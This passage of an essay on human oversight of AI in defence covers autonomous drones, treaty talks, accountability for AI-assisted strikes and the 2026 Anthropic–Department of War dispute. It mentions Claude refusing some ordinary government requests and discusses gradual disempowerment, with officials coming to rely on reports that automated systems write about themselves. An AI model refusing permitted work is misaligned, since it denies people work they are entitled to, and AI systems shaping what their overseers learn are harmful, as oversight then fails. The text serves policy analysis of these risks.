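Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision before adopting it, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. Elected representatives or the public would then review the justification. This is probably the most important remedy, because it lets a government conclude that a decision is unsuitable for a machine even with human oversight. It is also slow, and a military at war is unlikely to accept it.

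Operators can sometimes avoid choosing between speed and judgement by letting software take an urgent, reversible action and leaving the lasting decision to a person. For example, the software blocks the suspicious laptop at once, but the block ends after 20 minutes unless an analyst confirms it. This works for connections, payments and accounts, but not for an interceptor. It would fail if analysts confirmed every block out of habit. Analysts would also need regular practice without the software, like Belmont's police officers.

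### Weapons that choose their own targets

Governments have argued most concretely about human control over weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention in those steps. This definition covers defensive guns such as Phalanx as well as attack drones, so any treaty would have to address both.

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station. Ukrainian officers and experts concluded that AI then chose the exact target, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get past a neighbouring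 building and exploded there.

In earlier drones, an operator usually picked the target and AI only steered the last stretch of the flight. The evidence that this one was different comes from wreckage of this drone and others, in which investigators found small Nvidia computers with pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. The drones also lacked antennas for remote control, but *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* ("Russia is testing a new AI weapon. There are first victims") in Rzeczpospolita points out that this alone proves little, because a drone could be following a preprogrammed route. Ukraine is a party to the war, and experts said this would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold.

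People chose the target of the drone in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), although the article's wording may suggest no person was involved. They chose a petrol station in a city, and that decision put civilians in danger. A pilot steering by video might have avoided the wall, but might equally have hit the station with more people around it. The case is weak evidence that having people approve each strike would save civilians, since Russian drones with human pilots have killed many. It is stronger evidence about the limits of tracking software, which can recognise propane tanks without recognising a student standing next to them.

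According to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), British defence officials may drop the requirement that people always choose targets, and other NATO members are debating similar changes. One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Jamming adds practical pressure to loosen these rules, because when Russian forces cut the radio link to a Ukrainian drone, nobody can approve its target, and the drone must either choose one or fail.

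The official may be right about winning, since a side that takes twenty seconds to fire may lose battles to one that takes two. But an enemy's indifference does not improve the judgement of one's own machines. In the rule, it raises *L* and leaves *p* and *C* unchanged. His argument is most persuasive for drones attacking tanks on an empty battlefield and hardly persuasive in a city.

Diplomats have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 an expert group agreed on possible elements of an agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the group's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But it reports that states including Russia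 and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the text, which no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. A commander needs predictability and reliability to know whether a weapon will act in line with her reasons, and investigators need explainability and traceability to link an attack to a person.

The convention's review conference, held every five years, met from 16 to 20 November. dnoticias.pt's *Portugal e mais 97 países apoiam tratado que limite armas autónomas* (2026) ("Portugal and 97 other countries support a treaty to limit autonomous weapons") lists the states' positions as observers recorded them. One Anews report describes the campaigners' demands, and another describes those of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

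| Party | Position |
| --- | --- |
| 98 states, including Brazil, China, France, Italy and Portugal | Support a binding treaty |
| United States | Prefers an agreement without legal obligations |
| Russia, Poland and Japan | Want discussions to continue as before, without negotiations |
| Spain, India, Morocco, Turkey and Canada | Did not make their position clear |
| Red Cross | Wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest |
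| Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups | Wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, with restrictions on the rest |

These positions are less clear-cut than they look in the table. In earlier talks, China proposed banning only weapons with an extreme combination of features, including that nobody could stop them after launch, so it could support a treaty that hardly affects its own arsenal. The Red Cross proposal would probably allow Phalanx, since the gun targets missiles and aircraft and its crew can switch it off. The proposal's ban on weapons that target people might not have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone, because the drone was apparently looking for propane tanks. The Red Cross has also recommended restricting the use of autonomous weapons near civilians, which would have covered the drone much more clearly.

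The conference takes decisions by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. The members agreed to develop an instrument over the next two years. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will recommend in 2028 whether the result should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a binding one was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) ("Russia blocked an agreement on limiting autonomous weapons during UN talks") adds that Ukraine, which has more recent experience of these weapons than almost any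 other country, was among the states that supported or could accept a binding protocol.

Supporters could go to the UN General Assembly instead, where no state has a veto. In October, 163 states backed a resolution there calling for negotiations. The precedent is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which governments concluded outside the convention after consensus talks had produced only weak rules. More than 160 states joined it and destroyed tens of millions of mines, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face similar pressure, and it would be harder to verify. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors once distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement shows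 whether a person chose a drone's target, and a software change could turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one overnight.

### Many small delegations

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann et al., 2025) argues that even if governments got each of these decisions right, the combined effect might still be bad for people, because economies, cultures and states have served people partly out of need for them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI rebels and no one plans a coup. Changes in one area could also speed up changes in another, for example if companies that profit from automation lobby governments to remove laws that slow it down.

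Defensive systems could follow this path one sensible step at a time. A city lets software block fraudulent payments, since waiting costs money and mistakes are easy to correct. Next it lets software cut off infected computers, then direct police patrols, then decide which emergency calls need an officer. Each step satisfies the decision rule. After fifteen years the city employs few people who could do any of these jobs, and the councillors who oversee the systems depend on reports that the systems write. Reviewing each step separately would not have prevented this, because no single step caused it. Each delegation weakens people's ability to decide only slightly, so an operator who calculates *C* case by case will always leave that loss out.

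The argument has little direct evidence. The colonoscopy study may show one of its mechanisms on a small scale, but no country has yet delegated enough to test all of it. The argument also faces a good objection. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that people can lose it at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. A train passenger, for example, chooses her destination without controlling the brakes. On this view, the city's residents remain in control as long as they can set the aims of its systems, find out whether the systems achieve them, and change course if they don't.

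Each of those abilities can weaken over time, though. Residents can find out how the police software performs only if somebody independent understands it, and they can change course only if they have kept a working alternative, as Belmont did. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have and limiting AI's influence where it grows too large. Researchers have no accepted way to measure people's influence, and counting automated decisions would give a deleted spam message the same weight as an arrest.

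## Accountability for what a defensive system does

A city that lets software direct its police patrols can still correct the software's mistakes if somebody has to answer for them. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or professional body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

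Suppose a hospital's security software mistakes a backup for an attack and cuts nurses off from patient records for an hour, and a patient dies. The hospital is accountable if its managers must tell a health inspector why the software could act alone, and the inspector can reject their answer and order changes. Consequences only have to be possible, so a good explanation may end the matter. If the hospital publishes the software's log, it is transparent, but nobody has to explain what the log contains. If a court orders the hospital to compensate the family, it is liable, though it could also settle the claim without explaining anything. Newspapers that call the analyst on duty careless are blaming her, perhaps without hearing her side.

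Many people contribute to what an organisation does, so it is often unclear who the actor should be. Bovens considers four options. A forum can hold the whole organisation accountable, but a fine on a ministry comes out of taxpayers' money. It can hold the head accountable, even though the head may have known nothing, or hold every member equally accountable, which is unfair to a junior clerk. The fairest option is to hold each person accountable for their own contribution, but the forum then needs to know who did what.

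### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can be held responsible for what the machine does. People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because that party can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so its manufacturer can't predict its behaviour and its operator may be unable to correct it in time. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept the gap.

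Robert Sparrow used a similar idea against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). His argument runs as follows:

- A war is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
- A fully autonomous weapon chooses targets for reasons that its makers and users cannot fully predict.
- The designers are not responsible for a wrong choice if they warned the buyer that the weapon might make one.
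- The commander is not responsible, because her orders do not determine whom the weapon attacks.
- The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.
- Nobody is therefore responsible, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who makes his own choices in battle but is too young to bear full responsibility for them.

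People can be responsible for harm they did not predict in detail, so the designers of a defensive system may be responsible even if they could not predict exactly what it would do. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him badly. The workmen could not have foreseen an explosion, but they could have foreseen that a child might burn himself, and the House of Lords held that this was enough for liability. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, apply the same reasoning to AI agents. They conclude that an agent's unpredictability does not excuse the company that deployed it, because the company knew about that risk at the time.

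Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the premise that a commander must choose each target to control whether a weapon harms people. She has that control because she decides whether the weapon goes into action at all. An officer doesn't choose each shot her troops fire, either. On Himmelreich's view, the people who sent the drone to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had control over the danger to anyone there.

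His reply works less well for freak accidents. If an officer tests a battery thoroughly, places it far from any air route, and it still shoots down a lost glider, she had very little control over the pilot's death. But people already accept that some deaths are accidents. The gap would be a serious problem only if autonomous systems made such cases common, or if operators could pass off deaths from careless deployment as accidents.

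In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a special gap in responsibility. He argues that responsibility is a flexible set of practices, such as asking for reasons, expressing disapproval and imposing penalties, which people adapt to whomever they are dealing with. In his view, people can extend some of these practices to machines by correcting, restricting or switching off a system that misbehaves.

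This may prevent another death, but it offers little to relatives who want someone to admit a wrong. The philosopher John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but no one is a suitable target. Treating the machine as responsible could also let its owner escape blame. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements to a customer, and made the airline pay.

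A narrower gap exists in criminal law, where war crimes generally require intent, so a court may have nobody to convict if no one meant to attack civilians. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* draws on the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who proposed in 2016 that states should answer for such harm as "war torts". Existing law supports part of this idea, because it treats the conduct of a state's armed forces as the state's own, whether a person or a machine carried it out. A ministry can therefore be an accountable actor in Bovens's sense even if none of its employees deserves criminal punishment.

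### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes one person takes too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. When the system fails, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

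In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software repeatedly changed how it classified her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person to stay alert for hours while a machine did the driving.

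Blame has also shifted since an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike was an attack, not a defensive operation, but the same kinds of software and staff support both. In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials believed human analysts had missed signs that part of a military compound had become a school.

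According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays a Bloomberg report, a Pentagon inquiry found that some staff had relied too heavily on AI, expecting Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, to flag outdated intelligence. Officials also pointed to the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to check targets, and to cuts in the staff who protect civilians. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data.

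Both accounts can be true, but a public argument over whether "humans" or "AI" caused the deaths can easily leave out the senior people who set the pace and cut the staff. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that American law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on AI's part in preparing them. A commander could therefore have to answer for a target she had only seconds to examine. A forum can guard against this by asking whether the person blamed had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm, and if not, who decided to withhold them.

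### Secrecy and attacks that never happened

A forum can question an operator only about things it knows happened. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, a helicopter attack killed two farm workers on their way home and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that AI from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the targeting system, had detected their vehicle after human observers missed it. The ground commander then called in the attack. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so for seven years outsiders could not have asked about it.

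Even a forum that knows what to ask may get no answer. In March 2026 more than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the Minab school as a target and whether a person had checked it, and 46 senators sent a similar request. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reported on 24 March that the lawmakers were still waiting for an official explanation. As members of the minority party, they could not compel one.

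Some secrecy is justified, which is why Bengio wants his laboratories to keep much of their research confidential. But secrecy can also hide mistakes, and the operator usually decides what to withhold.

It is also hard to prove that a defence works, because success means an attack did not happen. Suppose a company says its firewall blocked a million attacks yesterday. Most were probably automatic scans that would have failed anyway. If one in 10,000 would have succeeded without the firewall, it prevented 100 intrusions. If one in a million would have, it prevented one, and the log would be the same.

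Claims of success can be far too high even when the attack is visible. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot batteries had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scud missiles they had engaged. The Army later claimed much lower rates. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements. The Army had not collected the data needed to tell whether the other engagements failed.

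In 2013 Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said that surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or activities. When a Senate committee questioned him that October, he accepted that the bulk collection of telephone records had been crucial in only one or perhaps two. The committee could correct the claim because its members had access to classified information about the cases.

Outsiders are less able to assess Maven. Shabibi found no evidence that it reduced harm in Somalia, where civilian deaths rose after the military introduced it in December 2017. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* adds that policy changes also contributed to the rise. The military classifies the number of strikes that Maven aided, so outsiders cannot separate the two causes or test the claim that the system makes strikes more accurate.

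Operators could produce better evidence without revealing much to attackers. An inspector could stage unannounced mock attacks and count how many the system stops. A bank could turn on a new fraud detector in half its branches, chosen at random, and compare losses after six months. Neither method works well for rare catastrophes such as surprise missile attacks, because too few occur to show whether a defense works.

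### One strike in Iraq

Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that the US Department of War, asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it was not possible to determine whether AI was used. Her account broadens a statement that a military spokesperson made a few weeks earlier about a single strike, in reply to an investigation by The Independent and Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths.

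On the night of 2 February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that had killed three Americans in Jordan. That month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision to identify threats. One of the strikes hit a parked car in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away.

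According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), the spokesperson first said a comprehensive internal investigation had found no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

The first answer carries little weight if the investigation never looked for AI. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to select targets. The second answer may mean that the spokesperson's office lacked access to the records, or that nobody made any. Better disclosure would solve the lack of access, but missing records can only be prevented by making them at the time of the strike.

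It is also uncertain whether AI made any difference to al-Rawi's death. The software might have identified the car correctly, and the people who approved the strike might have failed to notice him nearby. The public record is also confusing. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, the group's case file on the strike, notes that the US military admitted two civilian deaths that night without saying whether they occurred in Iraq or Syria. One source listed al-Rawi among a militia's dead, so Airwars counted him only in its highest estimate of civilian deaths. The military nevertheless sent his brother a letter of condolence in January 2025 that did not explain what had happened. The brother says the family received no compensation.

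Military accountability can fail without any AI. CBS News' *U.S. military concludes airstrike in Syria last May killed a civilian* (2024) describes a 2023 strike that the military first said had killed a senior al-Qaeda leader. The military took almost a year to conclude that the dead man was a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto, and its investigation recommended no accountability action. AI may make such cases even harder to investigate.

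That question is not hard to answer if staff label AI's contribution at the time. Airwars reports that in 2025 the director of the US agency that runs Maven said the agency had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. Labelling is not universal, even for paperwork. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the British defence ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information.

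### What accountability takes in practice

A useful log would contain the data the system received, its software version, the threshold in use, the system's recommendation, and what the person who approved the action saw and for how long. Someone outside the unit should hold a copy, since the unit has a reason to get rid of a log that embarrasses it.

Logs also help operators find faults. In 1991 American commanders in the Gulf chose not to attach recorders to their Patriot batteries because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli crews recorded data and found that the radar's tracking drifted after hours of continuous use. Engineers wrote a correction, but it reached the battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia the day after that battery failed to track a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers on 25 February.

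Each system also needs a named person who answers for it. Australia's defence policy requires an "Accountable Officer" for the actions of every function that uses AI, and forbids transferring that accountability to a technology. The officer should be senior enough to block the system's deployment or switch it off. Otherwise, naming her only decides in advance who will be blamed for failures she could not prevent.

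Some checks have to come before anyone uses the system. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* found that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. A review covers only the version that the lawyers examined, so a significant update, such as retraining a drone's software in the field, should trigger a new review.

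Independent inspectors with security clearance can question an operator without exposing its methods to attackers. In 2019 Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose staff can read secret files, found that the security service MI5 had been storing intercepted data unlawfully. MI5 had known about the problem for years before it told him, so inspectors also need the power to look for violations themselves. Their independence can be fragile. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had assessed the NSA's telephone programme, leaving it without a quorum.

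People wrongly flagged by a system can complain only if they know about it. In 2004 an FBI agent ticked the wrong boxes on a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the American no-fly list. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport the following January. She sued, the government repeatedly invoked secrecy, and she learned the cause only after a trial that ended nearly nine years later. No AI was involved, but an algorithm that nominated people for the list could repeat such a mistake thousands of times.

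Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated calculations to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits, and left them to prove that they didn't owe the money. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, which could compel ministers and officials to testify, reported in 2023, long after most of the harm was done.

To pass the test of contestability, an operator would therefore have to start by giving people notice and reasons, and then review their challenges quickly. The operator should also tell everyone who received a false flag that it was wrong, because correcting one database does little if the police have already copied the flag into another. When reasons must stay secret, British courts can appoint a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who challenges the evidence on the person's behalf. This is better than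 nothing, but the advocate generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with the person, who may be the only one able to explain it.

### A registry of AI systems

Blycha and colleagues want to build several of these requirements into software. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November 2026, starts with a registry that is independent of AI companies and ties each AI system to an identified person or organisation. Each entry links to documents that set out what the system may do, partly in legal language and partly in code. Before the system acts, a program called a legal interlock checks the proposed act against these documents, then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person, and records the result.

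In a military version, the documents would name the Accountable Officer and include the commander's mission plan. A drone that lost radio contact would still stay inside its permitted area, and its authority to act would end at limits set before launch. The military could require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer for some kinds of attack. An inquiry could then establish who authorised a strike, under which orders and on what data. If Maven had worked this way in 2024, the spokesperson could probably have found out whether AI helped to choose the car in al-Qaim.

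The architecture does much less to improve the decisions themselves. Blycha and colleagues accept that a commander must still judge whether an attack is lawful and proportionate, that the weapon still needs a legal review, and that their system records careless approvals but does not prevent them. If an officer has to approve 80 strikes in an hour, the log will record 80 approvals under her name. It would be fairer to her, and more useful to an inquiry, if the log also recorded how long she had for each decision and who set the pace.

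Another weakness is that the legal documents mainly allocate responsibility between registered parties. Bystanders and people whom a system wrongly flags are usually not registered, so they generally have to rely on ordinary law if they are harmed. An interlock could also forge or suppress its own records, and Blycha and colleagues have not finished analysing such threats. They are testing the architecture in simulations on a supercomputer, but have published no results. A registry supplies only evidence, so somebody with clearance must still be able to read a military log and impose consequences.

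### A score for human control

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, from October 2026, would make states answer for harm caused by the cyber weapons they deploy, even if no person chose the target. States using weapons that can choose their own targets and actions would have duties similar to those EU law places on very large online platforms, which must assess the risks they create, accept independent audits and give researchers access to data. A panel with independent experts would review each weapon, and parliament would have to authorise any that could attack civilian targets.

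To judge whether people have enough control over a weapon, the framework gives it a score between 0 and 1 on each of five questions:

| Question | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| How well does the state understand the system? (*U*) | 0.25 |
| How well can it predict the system's actions? (*P*) | 0.25 |
| Can an operator stop the system in real time? (*O*) | 0.30 |
| Is there time to intervene before harm becomes irreversible? (*T*) | 0.10 |
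| Can an outside body check the records afterwards? (*A*) | 0.10 |

The total is 0.25*U* + 0.25*P* + 0.30*O* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*A*. The pass mark depends on the target. Let *π* be the probability that the most civilian of the possible targets really is civilian, and *R* the smallest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. The pass mark is

0.7*π* + 0.3(1 − 1/*R*).

The paper sets *R* at 15, a figure no court has adopted. The pass mark is 0.875 if *π* is 0.85, and 0.98 if the target is certainly civilian, such as a hospital.

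Eleven real cyber operations scored between 0.19 and 0.66, so all of them failed. Governments or security companies had attributed these operations to states, and they included the 2017 NotPetya attack, which caused about $10 billion of damage. The scores are not very informative about defensive systems, because nobody would expect a state that sabotages another country's power grid to submit its software to outside audit.

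The researchers found no autonomous government defence to score, so they scored a hypothetical one. It defends a state's networks, has passed a public legal review and cannot disrupt or destroy anything outside those networks. It logs every action for the legislature to review, and an operator can stop it at any moment. It scored 0.91, which passes if *π* is at most 0.90 but fails for wholly civilian targets.

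The invented system failed when the researchers had three "independent raters" score all the cases. All three put it between 0.80 and 0.82, below the 0.875 pass mark. The raters were copies of one large language model, not human experts. Their close agreement is weak evidence that the scoring rules are clear, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. But even on its original scores, the invented system would fail if each score were 0.035 lower. The researchers call its pass the weakest claim in their paper and leave open whether any real system could pass. The raters did agree that all eleven real operations fail, and scored them even lower.

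Averaging the five answers also hides weaknesses. A system that scored 0.60 on the operator's ability to stop it and perfectly on everything else would score 0.88 overall and pass at *π* = 0.85. The researchers therefore require a separate check on each answer.

The framework is hardest to apply to the fastest defences, which nobody can stop in time because they are useful only at machine speed. Such a defence would get no marks for whether people can stop it, so even with full marks for everything else it would score 0.70 and pass only if *π* were at most 0.6. The paper suggests that this may be the right result, since nobody could halt a misfire. Alternatively, defensive systems could have their own pass mark, with more weight on prediction and audit. States would then have a reason to call their weapons defensive, so an outside body would have to decide which systems qualify.

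The proposed treaty would also let a state avoid responsibility if it could prove that its system had passed and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. Putting the burden of proof on the state is sensible because it holds the records. But someone injured by a malfunction might then receive nothing because of a score that depends heavily on who assigns it. A better rule would let a good score protect officials from punishment but still require the state to compensate the victim.

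## Who may set the limits

An outside panel can check a defensive system against a rule only if someone had the authority to make it. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) went to court over how much of that authority a company has when it supplies the AI.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version called Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the arrangement in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms of use gave the military more freedom than ordinary customers have, including permission for offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

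Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits. Once the department had installed a model, the company could not read what users typed, change the model or switch it off.

For more than a year the department raised no security concern about the terms. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, the department insisted on "all lawful uses" for itself and its contractors. Anthropic gave up every restriction except the two on surveillance and weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI.

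Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since the government would be treating Claude as a danger to national security in one case and as essential to it in the other.

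Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Anthropic did not oppose military work, and his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) opens by stressing the importance of using AI to defend democracies.

### The supply chain designation

On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, that ban would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

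The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that it applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

The justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He argued that the department would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile party, which might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. He also complained that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operations and had used the press to apply pressure. Two days after writing the memorandum, and a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and told him, "I think we are very close here."

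### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition, because the law is aimed at hidden attacks such as malicious code and Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. By then the department had dropped its claim that the company could interfere with an installed model, and argued instead that it might "poison" a future version. Lin found no reason to expect this, and noted that the department and its contractors test every new model before they use it.

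Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had told Congress that no milder measure would be enough, but had not discussed any. Lin threw out the designation and granted a permanent injunction, but the department could still buy its AI from other companies.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. Challenges under this law went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court gave more weight to the military's control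 over its AI supply during a war than to one company's financial losses.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports the majority's view that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company did nothing further to the model. According to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling, so a supplier's motives do not matter. The judges also cited Claude's past refusals of government requests, which Anthropic had since resolved, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In one such case, the ordinary commercial model had declined some questions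 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The rulings can both be right about the law, because the definitions differ, but the judges disagree about what happened. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for its treatment, whereas the D.C. majority attributed the designation to the company's refusal of a contract term. Lin also thought proper procedure might have changed Hegseth's mind, while the majority thought the 2018 law's procedures would have made no difference.

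The military kept using Claude for some time after the quarrel, including in the war with Iran. The department set 30 September as its deadline for ending its dealings with Anthropic. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin cites news reports from April that the NSA, which is part of the department, had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding flaws in software. At least at that time, one part of the department was adopting Anthropic's technology for defence while another was removing it.

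Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when his article appeared.

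### The government's case

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war or question the general running it. Amodei was not elected, and a company that can forbid a military use Congress allows gains some power over how the country defends itself without having to answer to the public for how it uses that power.

In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, saying he did not want his company to be complicit in a major escalation of the war. Whether or not he was right, a private citizen had limited what an army at war could do. People who are glad that Anthropic refused to help with mass surveillance might object if a supplier switched off an air defence system because its owner sympathised with the attacker.

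Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that sells the military something it depends on and then reserves control over lawful uses. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander with 90 seconds to stop a missile could not do that. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the limits in its terms of use.

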